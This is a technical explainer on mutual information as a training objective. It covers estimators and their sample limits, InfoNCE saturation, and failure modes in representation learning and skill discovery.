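# How mutual-information objectives fail in representation learning, agent training and alignment

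## What mutual information is and how it became a training objective

Mutual information measures how much learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another, for example how far a blood test narrows down a diagnosis. It comes from information theory, the branch of mathematics that Claude Shannon founded in 1948 to describe communication over noisy channels. Since the late 1980s, researchers have used it as a training objective, a number that a system is trained to raise or lower. Some train networks to turn raw data such as pixels into features that keep as much information as possible about the data. Others reward an agent, a system that learns by acting, for behaviours that an observer can tell apart. More recently, researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, have used it to tie a language model's answers to written principles.

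Mutual-information objectives are attractive because they need few or no labels and often no hand-written reward. But a system can score well on such an objective without doing what its designer wanted, and several of the reasons can be seen in the definition of mutual information.

### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

The entropy of a variable X is the average uncertainty about X before anyone observes it:

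H(X) = − Σ p(x) log p(x)

Entropy is measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is natural. One nat is about 1.44 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads three times in four has 0.81 bits, and a two-headed coin has 0. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes:

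KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

It is zero when p and q agree and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

Mutual information is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of two variables and the distribution they would have if they were independent:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))]

The fraction inside the logarithm is the density ratio. It is above 1 for pairs that occur together more often than they would if the variables were independent, and below 1 for pairs that occur together less often. For continuous variables, an integral replaces the sum.

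For example, a robot begins each run by flipping a fair coin, Z. On heads, it stays in the left room. On tails, it ends up in the left or the right room with equal probability. The variable S is the room where it finishes.

| | Left room | Right room | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Tails | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |

The density ratio for heads and the left room is 0.50 / (0.50 × 0.75), or 4/3. For tails and the left room it is 2/3, and for tails and the right room it is 2. The empty cell contributes nothing. Therefore

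I(S;Z) = 0.50 log₂(4/3) + 0.25 log₂(2/3) + 0.25 log₂(2) ≈ 0.311 bits.

An observer who sees the room learns a little under a third of a bit about the coin. The robot could raise this to a full bit, the coin's entropy, by going right whenever the coin lands tails.

### Two decompositions, two kinds of algorithm

Mutual information is symmetric, and it equals a difference of entropies in either direction:

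I(S;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|S) = H(S) − H(S|Z)

The robot's coin starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. Finding the robot in the right room removes all of it, while finding it in the left room leaves 0.918 bits, because heads then has probability 2/3. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.689 bits, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.689 = 0.311 bits. We can also start with the uncertainty about the room, H(S), which is 0.811 bits. Heads determines the room and tails leaves 1 bit, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, and the mutual information is again 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits.

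Ralph Linsker of IBM discussed both forms in 1987 in *Towards an Organizing Principle for a Layered Perceptual Network*, a study of layered networks that process sensory signals. He observed that the network cannot control the entropy of its input, so maximising information means minimising what an observer of the output still does not know about the input. The other form suggested a different method to him, which was to make all the outputs equally likely and make each input lead to as few different outputs as possible.

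The difference matters more once an algorithm has to approximate the terms. *Explore, Discover and Learn* (Campos, Trott and colleagues, 2020) compares methods that give an agent a code z and train it to behave recognisably under each code. The agent's behaviour under one code is called a skill. The paper calls H(Z) − H(Z|S) the reverse form. In this form, the designer usually fixes the distribution of codes, p(z), so H(Z) is constant and training only has to make the code easy to guess from the states the agent visits. A network called the discriminator guesses the code by outputting a probability q(z|s), and the agent receives the reward log q(z|s) − log p(z).

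The forward form, H(S) − H(S|Z), requires a model of states instead of a model of codes. The reward is high when a state is likely under the agent's current code and unlikely under codes drawn at random. *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* (2019) trains such a model to predict the next state from the current state and the code, so the agent can also plan with its predictions.

The forward form also contains the entropy of states as an explicit term, which an algorithm can reward directly. Laskin, Liu and colleagues (2022) argue in *CIC* that the reverse form ensures diverse codes but not diverse behaviour. They grant that diverse codes would lead to diverse behaviour if the set of codes were large enough, but in practice designers use code spaces far smaller than the state space. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026) also adopts the forward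 form, to optimise state entropy explicitly. The two forms are equal only when every term is exact. Once a learned approximation replaces a term, they produce different errors and train the agent toward different behaviour.

### Relabelling, processing and the size of a difference

Two properties of mutual information help explain many of the later failures. The first is invariance under any reversible relabelling. Mutual information stays the same if we swap the names of the robot's rooms, record its position in millimetres instead of metres, or encrypt the record with a fixed key.

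In *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) illustrate the consequence with a thought experiment that compresses each half of an image with PNG. Because PNG is lossless, the compressed files share exactly as much information as the original halves. A linear classifier, which can only weight its inputs and add them up, would still probably do worse on the compressed bits than on the pixels, because the compressed information is in a form it cannot use.

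The second property is the data processing inequality. If T is computed from X alone, with no other access to Y, then

I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;Y).

*The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) notes that a compressed version of the data cannot convey more information than the original. The same is true of a representation, the features that a network called an encoder computes from raw data. For example, a representation of an image cannot hold more information about the digit shown than the pixels do. An encoder is useful because it rearranges information or discards some of it. Neither can increase mutual information with anything outside the image, so an encoder that copies its input already attains the maximum.

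Mutual information also doesn't measure how large a difference is. Suppose a four-legged robot has eight equally likely codes. In one solution, each code sends it ten metres in a different direction. In another, the robot stands still and each code bends one knee to a slightly different angle, which the sensors can read without error. An observer can identify the code every time in both cases, so the mutual information is log₂ 8, or 3 bits, in both. *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2022) points out that small movements are also easier to learn, so training is more likely to produce the second solution. *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) traces the problem to the KL divergence in the definition of mutual information, which doesn't take the distance between states into account.

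Mutual information also does not measure how much the information matters. Learning whether a patient has a disease counts the same as learning the result of a coin toss, provided the two outcomes were equally likely beforehand in each case. Shannon left this out of his theory deliberately. Weaver, in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction*, warned that a meaningful message and a nonsensical one can contain exactly the same amount of information. The omission helps a telephone engineer, whose line should carry whatever the caller wants to send, but it is a weakness when mutual information is all that guides a learning system.

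### The variational bound and the critic

The definition calls for probabilities that a designer rarely has. The robot's table supplies them, but a collection of photographs supplies only samples. In 2003 Barber and Agakov, in *The IM Algorithm*, proposed maximising a computable lower bound instead. The derivation is short. Write E for an average over pairs (x, y) from the joint distribution, and begin with

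I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = H(X) + E[log p(x|y)].

The unknown part is p(x|y), the true probability of each x given y. Substitute any approximation q(x|y), and account for the error:

E[log p(x|y)] = E[log q(x|y)] + E[KL(p(x|y)‖q(x|y))].

A KL divergence is never negative, so dropping the last term can only lower the total:

I(X;Y) ≥ H(X) + E[log q(x|y)].

This is the Barber–Agakov bound, a variational lower bound that is exact when q matches the true conditional distribution. In the robot example, q is a discriminator that takes the room as input and outputs probabilities for the coin. With the correct probabilities, the bound is 0.311 bits. With an overconfident discriminator that assigns 90% probability to heads in the left room and 90% to tails in the right room, it is only 0.056 bits, although the robot's behaviour is the same. A poor enough approximation can make the bound negative.

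Barber and Agakov's algorithm alternates between improving q with the encoder fixed and improving the encoder with q fixed. The bound can therefore rise during training because either the encoder or q has improved, but only changes to the encoder affect the mutual information. Barber and Agakov also showed that, for a given source of data, raising the bound raises a lower bound on the probability of reconstructing the input correctly from the output.

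Designers who want to limit mutual information need an upper bound on it. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) describes one that designers can compute when they know the encoder's output probabilities.

The lower bound has a practical drawback. It requires q(x|y) to be a proper probability distribution over x, which is simple for a coin and very hard for a video. A critic avoids this. It is a learned function f(x,y) that takes two samples and returns a score for how well they belong together. The score need not be a probability. Poole and colleagues build q from it:

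q(x|y) = p(x) e^f(x,y) / Z(y), where Z(y) is the average of e^f(x,y) over x from p(x).

Putting this into the bound cancels the unknown entropy H(X) and leaves

I(X;Y) ≥ E[f(x,y)] − E[log Z(y)].

The first term rewards high scores for true pairs, and the second penalises high scores for pairs put together at random. Training a critic therefore resembles training a classifier to separate true pairs from shuffled ones. Tschannen and colleagues explain that success at that task is evidence that the two variables share information. The best possible critic equals the logarithm of the density ratio, up to a term that depends on y alone. In the robot example, its scores in bits would be about 0.42 for heads and left, −0.58 for tails and left, and 1 for tails and right. The pair that never occurs would score minus infinity, which a real network can only approach.

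The remaining term contains the logarithm of an average, Z(y), and estimating that logarithm from a finite sample introduces bias. Researchers have handled this term in several ways, each giving a different estimator, or procedure for approximating mutual information from samples. In InfoNCE, the best-known estimator in representation learning, the critic tries to pick a sample's true partner from K candidates.

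### From perception to alignment

Linsker wanted to explain why, in vision, a simple rule that strengthens connections between correlated cells produces cells that respond to edges and contrast. He proposed the "infomax" principle, that each layer should convey as much information as possible about its input, subject to constraints. The information bottleneck, introduced in 1999, added a second variable, keeping information about a target while limiting information about the input. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined empowerment as the largest mutual information possible between an agent's actions and its later state. Campos and colleagues trace skill discovery back to this work. Mohamed and Rezende used a variational bound in 2015 to learn behaviours without a task, and in 2016 Gregor and colleagues replaced sequences of actions with a latent code, so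 that the agent could respond to what it observed along the way. Contrastive predictive coding, from van den Oord and colleagues in 2018, trained networks to match the features of one part of a sequence with those of a later part, and introduced InfoNCE. From 2024 researchers applied these objectives to language-model alignment, both to tie a model's answers to stated principles and to filter the features used by reward models, which are trained on preference judgements to score a model's outputs.

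### Three gaps between the score and the purpose

The first gap is between the true mutual information and the estimate that training increases, which may be far from the true value. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) notes that no estimator is accurate in every case and that users of neural estimators have had no accepted test for detecting failure. The paper's protocol aims to provide one. Mutual information also stays the same under every reversible recoding of the data, but no estimator can have that property, so the estimate depends on how the data are recorded.

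Even if mutual information could be calculated exactly, maximizing it would not guarantee a useful solution. Relabelling does not change mutual information, so very different solutions share the maximum. Some solutions are degenerate, meaning that they score at or near the maximum but lack what the designer wanted. *An Application of the Principle of Maximum Information Preservation to Linear Systems* (Linsker, 1988) gives an early example of such a tie. Linsker was looking for the best weights for a set of linear filters. With unlimited weights the information could grow without limit, so he required the squared weights of each filter to sum to one, a constraint he called "quite arbitrary". The optimum determined how strongly a filter should respond to each spatial frequency but left the phases free, so filters of quite different shapes did equally well. A definite shape emerged only when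 he assumed that longer connections are noisier. The solution then had an excitatory centre with inhibitory flanks, the centre-surround pattern familiar from biology.

Finally, the chosen variables can differ from what the designer cares about. Tishby and colleagues give the example of recorded speech. The relevant features are those that distinguish words if the second variable is a transcript, and those that distinguish voices if it is the speaker's identity. The formula is the same in both cases, so a designer can't use it to detect a wrong choice of variable.

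A better estimator can close the first gap without narrowing the other two, so it matters where a given failure comes from, and researchers disagree about this. Skill-discovery methods did badly on a standard benchmark, and Laskin and colleagues blame the estimators in use "rather than the objective itself". Park and colleagues, in their 2022 work on static skills, blame the objective. Campos and colleagues attribute the poor coverage they observed to limitations that arise in adapting the objective to current optimisation methods, which they distinguish from limitations of the objective itself. There is also evidence that closing one gap can widen another. Tschannen and colleagues found that tighter bounds on mutual information sometimes produced worse representations, which means that an estimator's errors had contributed to the better ones.

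## Why mutual information is hard to estimate from samples

Many methods estimate mutual information well from samples when the true value is small. When the true value is large, as it is between a sentence and its translation, a designer has to either make assumptions about the data or give up any guarantee that the estimate is right.

### A limit on what samples can certify

McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved this for lower bounds. Take any procedure that turns N sample pairs into a number, with the guarantee that the true mutual information is at least that large with 99% probability, whatever distribution the pairs came from. The theorem concerns every such distribution-free, high-confidence lower bound. If N is at least 50, then with probability at least 96% the number will be no larger than

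2 ln N + 5 nats.

This holds however large the true mutual information is.

For example, suppose X is a serial number and Y is an exact copy of it, so their mutual information equals the entropy of X. An analyst draws 1,000 records and finds 1,000 different numbers. They could come from an endless supply, with enormous mutual information, or from a pool of 50 million equally likely numbers, which has a 99% chance of producing no repeats in 1,000 draws. With the pool, the mutual information is ln 50,000,000, or 17.7 nats. The analyst cannot tell the two cases apart, so a lower bound that is valid in both cannot go much above 17.7 nats. The theorem's limit for 1,000 samples is 18.8 nats.

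The proof applies the same idea to any distribution. It replaces the rarest outcomes with a limited number of equally likely ones, chosen so that N samples would probably look the same. The number of outcomes needed grows as N², so its logarithm grows as 2 ln N.

McAllester and Stratos also proved a stricter limit for methods that treat mutual information as an ordinary KL divergence between true pairs, with distribution p, and shuffled pairs, with distribution q. Even a designer who knows p exactly, but has only N samples from q, cannot certify more than ln N. The proof mixes a little of p into q:

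q̃ = (1 − 1/N) q + (1/N) p.

Since q̃ is everywhere at least p/N, the ratio p/q̃ never exceeds N, and KL(p‖q̃) is at most ln N. With probability at least 1/4, N draws from q̃ include none from the added part, and then they are distributed exactly like draws from q. A procedure that is wrong on at most 1% of samples from q̃ can therefore return a value above ln N on at most 4% of samples from q.

By this stricter limit, certifying 20 nats takes at least e²⁰ samples, or about 485 million. The general theorem has looser constants and requires only about 1,800 samples for 20 nats, but its minimum also grows exponentially, and for 100 nats it requires at least 4 × 10²⁰. Even with the minimum number of samples, a designer may still be unable to certify the value.

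Under the theorem, an estimator may still correctly report 100 nats of mutual information from a few thousand samples, but nobody can establish from those samples alone that the estimate is right.

### The DV and NWJ bounds and their variance

The critic-based bound in the previous section contained the average logarithm of Z(y), which is hard to estimate. Two other bounds are easier to compute. E is again the average over true pairs, and E′ is the average over shuffled pairs, in which x and y are independent. The Donsker–Varadhan (DV) bound is

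I(X;Y) ≥ E[f(x,y)] − log E′[e^f(x,y)].

The Nguyen–Wainwright–Jordan (NWJ) bound replaces the logarithm with a straight line that lies above it, using log u ≤ u/e:

I(X;Y) ≥ E[f(x,y)] − E′[e^(f(x,y) − 1)].

Adding a constant to the critic doesn't change the DV bound, but the best critic for the NWJ bound is exactly 1 plus the logarithm of the density ratio. Sample averages estimate the NWJ bound without bias. The DV bound includes the logarithm of an average, which is biased when estimated from samples. Poole and colleagues point out that the usual DV estimate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true mutual information. MINE, a popular neural estimator that Belghazi and colleagues published in 2018, uses the DV bound. They claimed that the number of samples it needs grows only polynomially, but McAllester and Stratos traced that claim to a misapplied inequality.

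Both bounds depend on the average of e^f over shuffled pairs, which very rare pairs can dominate. Suppose X is one of 22,026 equally likely labels and Y is a copy of X, so the mutual information is 10 nats. The density ratio is 22,026 for a matching pair and 0 for any other. A shuffled pair matches by chance once in 22,026 times, so the true average ratio is 1. A batch of 128 shuffled pairs has a 99.4% chance of containing no match, in which case the sample average is 0. If one pair matches, the sample average is 172.

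In *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, Song and Ermon (2019) proved that large mutual information always has this effect. Let r be the density ratio. Its variance over shuffled pairs is

Var(r) = E′[r²] − 1 = E[r] − 1 ≥ e^(E[log r]) − 1 = e^I − 1.

The first step holds because r averages 1 over shuffled pairs, and the second because weighting shuffled pairs by r gives the distribution of true pairs. The inequality holds because the average of an exponential is never less than the exponential of the average. Averaging over n independent shuffled pairs divides the variance by n, so the NWJ estimate has a variance of at least (e^I − 1)/n, even with the best possible critic. The DV estimate has the same lower bound when n is large.

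| True mutual information (nats) | Smallest possible standard deviation of the NWJ estimate with 128 shuffled pairs | Shuffled pairs needed to bring that minimum down to 1 nat |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 | 7 |
| 5 | 1.07 | 148 |
| 10 | 13.1 | 22,026 |
| 20 | 1,947 | 485 million |

A worse critic can give a lower-variance estimate, but its bound is looser. Song and Ermon's estimator, SMILE, reduces variance by clipping extreme density ratios before averaging them. In their tests, its variance was nearly two orders of magnitude lower than NWJ's at a similar bias, but the clipped estimate is no longer a true lower bound on mutual information.

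### Bias and variance on Gaussian data

Mutual information between Gaussian variables can be calculated with a formula, so estimates can be checked against the true value. Poole and colleagues compared estimators on pairs of 20-dimensional Gaussians while varying the correlation. When the mutual information was high and the batch small, NWJ estimates with the best critic were right on average but varied widely. InfoNCE estimates varied little but were far too low, because they cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of candidates.

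Poole and colleagues also combined the two, using a weight α that raises InfoNCE's ceiling from log K to log(K/α), where K is the batch size. For a batch of 64 and α = 0.01, the ceiling rises from 4.2 to 8.8 nats. This setting gave the best estimates on a harder task, in which they mixed the coordinates of one variable and cubed the results. But no method had both low bias and low variance when the mutual information was large and the batch was small.

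McAllester and Stratos ran a similar test with 128-dimensional Gaussians and batches of 128. They tuned each estimator against the known mutual information, which a user with real data could not do.

| True value (nats) | DV | NWJ | InfoNCE | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.72 | 1.99 | 2.73 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 10.27 | 9.25 | 4.82 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 61.96 | 50.46 | 4.85 | 104.18 |

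Even these DV and NWJ figures make the estimators look better than they are. McAllester and Stratos report that both were highly unstable and that numerical overflow often produced completely wrong estimates.

### How other estimators escape the theorem

The last column of the table comes from an estimator proposed by McAllester and Stratos. It estimates mutual information as H(X) − H(X|Y), using one model trained to predict X alone and another trained to predict X from Y. A model's expected log loss is never below the corresponding entropy, so each model's loss gives an upper estimate of one term. The theorem does not restrict upper estimates, and their sampling error shrinks as 1/√N even when the entropy is large.

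The method gives up the guarantee because the difference between two overestimates can be too high or too low, depending on which model is worse. It gave about 120 bits on pairs of related news articles and about 55 on English–German sentence pairs. On shuffled pairs it gave −2.4 and −2.6 bits, which are close to the correct value of zero, although mutual information can't be negative. Under the general theorem, certifying 120 bits would take at least 10¹⁷ article pairs, and the training set had 68,348.

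The method also depends on how well the models suit the data. A somewhat wrong model did no harm in the Gaussian test, where logistic distributions gave an estimate of 104.16 nats. But Song and Ermon tested a related method that models each distribution separately, and it was the most accurate of their estimators on Gaussian data but did poorly once they cubed one of the variables.

A plug-in density-ratio estimate is another way to avoid the troublesome average of exponentials over shuffled pairs. Abdelaleem and colleagues describe one such method, f-DIME, which uses a variational bound only to train the critic. It then converts the critic into a density ratio and averages the ratio's logarithm over true pairs. Omitting the average over shuffled pairs also removes a check on the critic. If the learned ratio is twice the correct one everywhere, the plug-in estimate is too high by ln 2, or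 0.69 nats, and nothing in the final calculation corrects it.

Other methods assume that the data have a simple structure. Abdelaleem and colleagues explain the difficulty of high-dimensional data by counting cells. If each coordinate has a range of A and the finest detail in the distribution has size a, an estimator needs far more than (A/a)^K samples to cover K coordinates. With ten distinguishable levels per coordinate and 20 coordinates, there are 10²⁰ cells. But if the dependence between X and Y involves only a few hidden variables, the exponent is the number of hidden variables instead of K.

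Their 2025 protocol relies on this. It stops training early to limit overfitting, repeats the estimate on smaller subsets to see whether it changes with sample size, extrapolates to remove the bias, and reports a confidence interval. If the estimates are inconsistent, it flags the result as unreliable. On synthetic data with 500 observed dimensions and a low-dimensional dependence, it gave reliable estimates from as few as 256 samples. Many earlier tests had used a fresh batch at every training step, which hid the overfitting that occurs with a fixed dataset. The protocol's consistency checks can reveal a failure, but because the theorem applies to them too, they cannot certify a large value for arbitrary data.

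*MIST* (Gritsai, Richards and colleagues, 2025) replaces the hand-designed estimator with a network trained on 625,000 synthetic datasets with known mutual information. The network predicts the value directly from the samples. In tests with 10 to 500 samples, its mean squared error was roughly a tenth of that of KSG, a classical estimator based on distances between neighbouring points. On families of distributions absent from training, it was about a fifth of KSG's. The method assumes that new data resemble the training data. Errors grew when both the distribution and the number of dimensions were new, and the network cannot be relied on for values larger than those in its training data.

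Diffusion-based estimators use networks that learn to remove noise from data. In *MMG* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), the network removes noise from x, sometimes with y as a hint and sometimes without. The more y reveals about x, the more the hint helps. An exact formula relates the two:

I(X;Y) = ½ ∫ [error without y − error with y] dγ,

where error means the smallest achievable mean squared error and γ is the ratio of signal to noise. A real network only approximates the smallest error, and the two errors enter with opposite signs, so the estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

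MMG's best version succeeded on 39 of 40 tasks in a standard synthetic benchmark, compared with 35 for MINDE, an earlier diffusion estimator. But the true values in that benchmark are all below 2 nats, where the exponential limits hardly matter. When Yu and colleagues tested values from 10 to 15 nats, the version that did best on the benchmark gave systematically low estimates, and a different version was more accurate.

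### Consistency tests on images

The true mutual information between most real images is unknown, so Song and Ermon proposed testing whether an estimator's results satisfy the known properties of mutual information. They ran these tests on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs).

- **Independence.** X is an image and Y is its top few rows. The estimate should be zero when Y shows no rows, and it should never fall as Y shows more.
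- **Data processing.** X is two copies of one image. Y is the top rows of the first copy and three fewer rows of the second. The second copy adds nothing new, so the estimate should stay the same as for one copy.
- **Additivity.** X is two unrelated images, and Y is the top rows of both. The estimate should be twice that for one image.

No estimator passed all three tests of independence, data processing and additivity. The estimator that modelled each distribution separately passed additivity almost perfectly, but it failed independence and did poorly on data processing with CIFAR-10. MINE failed data processing on MNIST, possibly because of numerical problems. InfoNCE, MINE and SMILE all failed additivity unless Y contained very few rows of the image. As Y included more rows, the ratio of the estimate for two images to the estimate for one fell from the correct value of 2 towards 1.

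The newer estimators have mixed results. MIST approximately passed the independence test but failed the other two tests on MNIST, with highly variable ratios. Yu and colleagues report that MMG passed all three, but they first compressed the images with autoencoders, networks that learn to encode an input as a short code and reconstruct it. Song and Ermon applied their critics directly to the images. MMG's success is therefore evidence about a diffusion estimator combined with good compression, and does not show that MMG would pass on raw pixels.

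### Which estimators work where in 2026

*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, July 2026) compared three families of estimators and found that none was best in every case. The benchmark includes real images with known mutual information. For example, two CIFAR-10 photographs drawn at random from the same class share only the class, so their mutual information is at most ln 10, or about 2.3 nats.

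| Family | Where it does well | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour (KSG and others) | Few dimensions; cheap to run | Raw images and other high-dimensional data |
| Variational (MINE, NWJ, InfoNCE) | Low mutual information, even with 500 samples; compressed images | High mutual information; raw photographs |
| Diffusion (MINDE) | Many dimensions with high mutual information | Small samples; some compressed images |

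The variational estimators failed completely on raw CIFAR-10 pixels. After a trained network had reduced each photograph to 16 features, their errors were at most 0.03 nats, and KSG's were at most 0.01. In theory, a neural critic could learn such features itself, but in these tests it did not. Compression can discard information that the two variables share, but it worked here because the features retained the class.

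The diffusion estimators handled large values best but were sensitive to how the data were represented. On 64-dimensional Gaussians with a true mutual information of 128 nats, one version of MINDE gave an estimate of about 100. Foresti and colleagues then passed each coordinate through a reversible function that made its values uniform. This did not change the true mutual information, but the estimate fell to about 50. The sharp edges of the uniform distribution are hard for a denoising network to learn.

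Foresti and colleagues argue that some failures come from the problem itself and would affect almost any estimator. One cause is that the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with the mutual information. For example, suppose Y records which of n equal intervals contains X. The mutual information is ln n, but it takes at least n samples to see every interval once.

Numerical precision also makes mutual information hard to estimate. The mutual information between two Gaussian variables rises from 6.56 nats at a correlation of 0.999999 to infinity at a correlation of exactly 1. The difference between these correlations is close to the rounding error of single-precision arithmetic, and estimates in the benchmark levelled off near 6.56 nats.

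Mutual information is also hard to estimate because rare events can carry most of it. Suppose two variables both equal a fixed error symbol 99% of the time, and otherwise both equal the same message, drawn uniformly from a million. Their mutual information is 0.19 nats, and about 95% of it comes from the messages. A sample of 100 pairs has a 37% chance of containing no messages, in which case even an estimator that used the exact density ratio would give 0.01 nats.

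### Whether training needs an accurate value

One partly correct defence of these estimators is that training needs only the direction in which to change the encoder, not the value of mutual information. A designer who maximises the Barber–Agakov bound, for example, can ignore the unknown entropy of the data because the encoder cannot change it. Song and Ermon agree that an estimate wrong by a constant factor would still be useful. Poole and colleagues suggest that gradients of mutual information may be easier to estimate than its value.

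Their own experiment shows that gradients can have the same problems. They used a Gaussian encoder for which they could calculate the true gradient, and measured how far each bound's gradient was from it. Bounds close to InfoNCE were the most accurate when the batch and the mutual information were small, and bounds close to NWJ were the most accurate when both were large. They also found that training a critic with the NWJ bound could be unstable because the bound contains an exponential.

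The best evidence for the defence comes from MIST. Gritsai and colleagues generated 32 random features, only two of which affected an outcome. They then adjusted the weights in a weighted sum of the features to raise its estimated mutual information with the outcome. MIST identified the two relevant features more accurately and consistently than MINE or KSG, even though it fails two of the three consistency tests. But the weighted sum and the outcome were each a single number, which is a much easier case than an image and its representation. The methods also searched for the weights differently, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of the estimator. Gritsai and colleagues caution that MIST may need more work before it is reliable as a general training objective.

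The defence fails when the error changes with the encoder, because training then follows the gradient of the error as well as that of the mutual information. For example, if an estimator fails the additivity test by scoring two unrelated images hardly higher than one, an encoder that already represents the first image gains little by representing the second, although doing so would double the true mutual information. Song and Ermon concluded that the practical successes of these estimators might have little to do with maximising mutual information.

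## Why InfoNCE saturates and what it measures instead

InfoNCE is the objective used in much of contrastive learning, in which an encoder learns by matching samples that belong together. Its estimates in the Gaussian tests are low because the objective is a multiple-choice question with K options.

### One training step

SimCLR, a popular framework for learning from unlabelled images, uses InfoNCE as follows:

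1. Take K images and alter each one at random in two ways, for example by cropping it or changing its colours. This gives K true pairs of views, (x₁, y₁) to (x_K, y_K).
2. Pass every view through the encoder to get its features.
3. Score every x against every y with the critic, which gives K² scores f(x_j, y_i). The critic is usually the cosine similarity of the two feature vectors divided by a constant τ, the temperature.
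4. For each y_i, turn its K scores into probabilities with a softmax. The true partner gets the probability P_i = e^f(x_i,y_i) / Σ_j e^f(x_j,y_i).
5. Average −log P_i over the batch to get the loss L, and adjust the encoder to reduce it.

The wrong candidates, or negatives, are views of the other images in the batch, so they need no extra data. The mutual information estimate is log K − L, where K is the number of candidates, including the correct one, and L is the average InfoNCE loss.

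Suppose K = 4 and the critic gives the true partner a score of 3 and the negatives scores of 1, 0 and 0. The softmax gives the true partner a probability of 0.81, so the loss is 0.21 nats. If every question in the batch had this loss, the estimate would be ln 4 − 0.21, or 1.18 nats. A critic that gave all four candidates the same score would have a loss of ln 4 and an estimate of zero.

### The log K ceiling and the vanishing gradient

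No probability exceeds 1, so the loss cannot fall below zero and the estimate cannot exceed log K. Beitollahi, Setayesh and colleagues (2026), in *A Mutual Information Perspective on Combining Sample-Wise and Feature-Wise Contrastive Learning*, derive the bound in a way that explains the ceiling. Let U be the position of the true partner among the candidates. Then

I(X;Y) ≥ I(U; y and its candidates) ≥ log K − E[L].

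The second step is the Barber–Agakov bound, with the softmax as the approximate distribution of U. InfoNCE therefore measures information about a position among K, which cannot exceed the position's entropy of log K. This is why InfoNCE levelled off at 4.85 nats, or ln 128, in McAllester and Stratos's test with batches of 128 pairs.

The gradient shrinks as the estimate approaches the ceiling. *Understanding InfoNCE* (Cheng, Wang and Zhang, 2025) gives the gradient of one question's loss with respect to the scores as −(1 − P) for the true pair and P_j for each negative, where P and P_j are the softmax probabilities. Dividing by τ gives the gradient with respect to the cosine similarities. In the example with four candidates, the gradient with respect to the scores is −0.19 for the true pair and 0.11, 0.04 and 0.04 for the negatives. Once the true partner has a probability of 0.999, the gradient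 for the true pair is only −0.001, and the gradients for the negatives add up to 0.001.

Saturation is a problem if the encoder still has more to learn. A representation that records only the main colours and rough layout of each photograph may be enough to tell apart a batch of 256 photographs. Encoding finer details would add to the mutual information, but it barely lowers the loss unless the batch contains two similar photographs.

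A small gradient does not always mean saturation. If different images can produce the same view, even the best critic should remain unsure. Cheng and colleagues calculate the probability at which the expected gradient for a pair of views reaches zero, which in the notation used here is r / (r + K − 1), where r is the density ratio. In a synthetic test with three categories, the probabilities they measured differed from the predictions by an average of at most 0.00003.

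### InfoNCE as a K-way Jensen–Shannon divergence

Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, identify the quantity that InfoNCE measures with its best critic. Fix y, and write q₁ for p(x|y), the distribution of true partners, and q₀ for p(x), the distribution of negatives. Let p_z be the distribution of the whole set of K candidates when the true partner is in position z, and let m be the average of p₁ to p_K. The K-way Jensen–Shannon divergence is

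JS_K = (1/K) Σ KL(p_z‖m).

JS_K measures how different the K arrangements are from their average, and so how well the true partner's position can be inferred from the candidates. Ryu and colleagues prove that the InfoNCE objective never exceeds JS_K and equals it exactly when e^f is proportional to q₁/q₀. InfoNCE is therefore a tight lower bound on JS_K rather than on the KL divergence D = KL(q₁‖q₀), whose average over y is the mutual information.

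The gap between the two has a simple form. Let q₀^K be the distribution of K candidates that are all negatives. Splitting log(p_z/q₀^K) into log(p_z/m) + log(m/q₀^K) and averaging gives

D − JS_K = KL(m‖q₀^K).

The right-hand side is zero only if true partners and negatives have the same distribution. If they differ, InfoNCE is below D at every finite K, even when log K is well above D. The DV and NWJ bounds, in contrast, equal the mutual information with an optimal critic.

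Ryu and colleagues also give a formula for a sharper ceiling, with D in bits:

D − log₂((2^D − 1)/K + 1).

The formula is not a valid upper bound, because its proof reverses Jensen's inequality, which relates the average of a logarithm to the logarithm of an average. For D = 2 bits, the formula gives 1.19 bits at K = 4 and 1.93 bits at K = 64. For D = 10 bits and K = 256, it gives 7.68 bits.

A simple counterexample is a variable Y that copies X, where X is one of 2^D equally likely symbols. With the best critic, only negatives that happen to equal the true partner can cause confusion. If there are N of them, the critic can do no better than to split its probability equally among N + 1 candidates. InfoNCE is then log₂ K minus the average of log₂(1 + N), which is above the supposed ceiling in every case:

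| True mutual information (bits) | K | log₂ K | Supposed ceiling | InfoNCE with the best critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1.19 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 64 | 6 | 1.93 | 1.97 |
| 10 | 256 | 8 | 7.68 | 7.76 |

With the inequality corrected, the formula gives a lower bound on how much mutual information InfoNCE can recover from this kind of data. The error does not affect the identification with JS_K or the conclusion that InfoNCE underestimates mutual information at every finite K.

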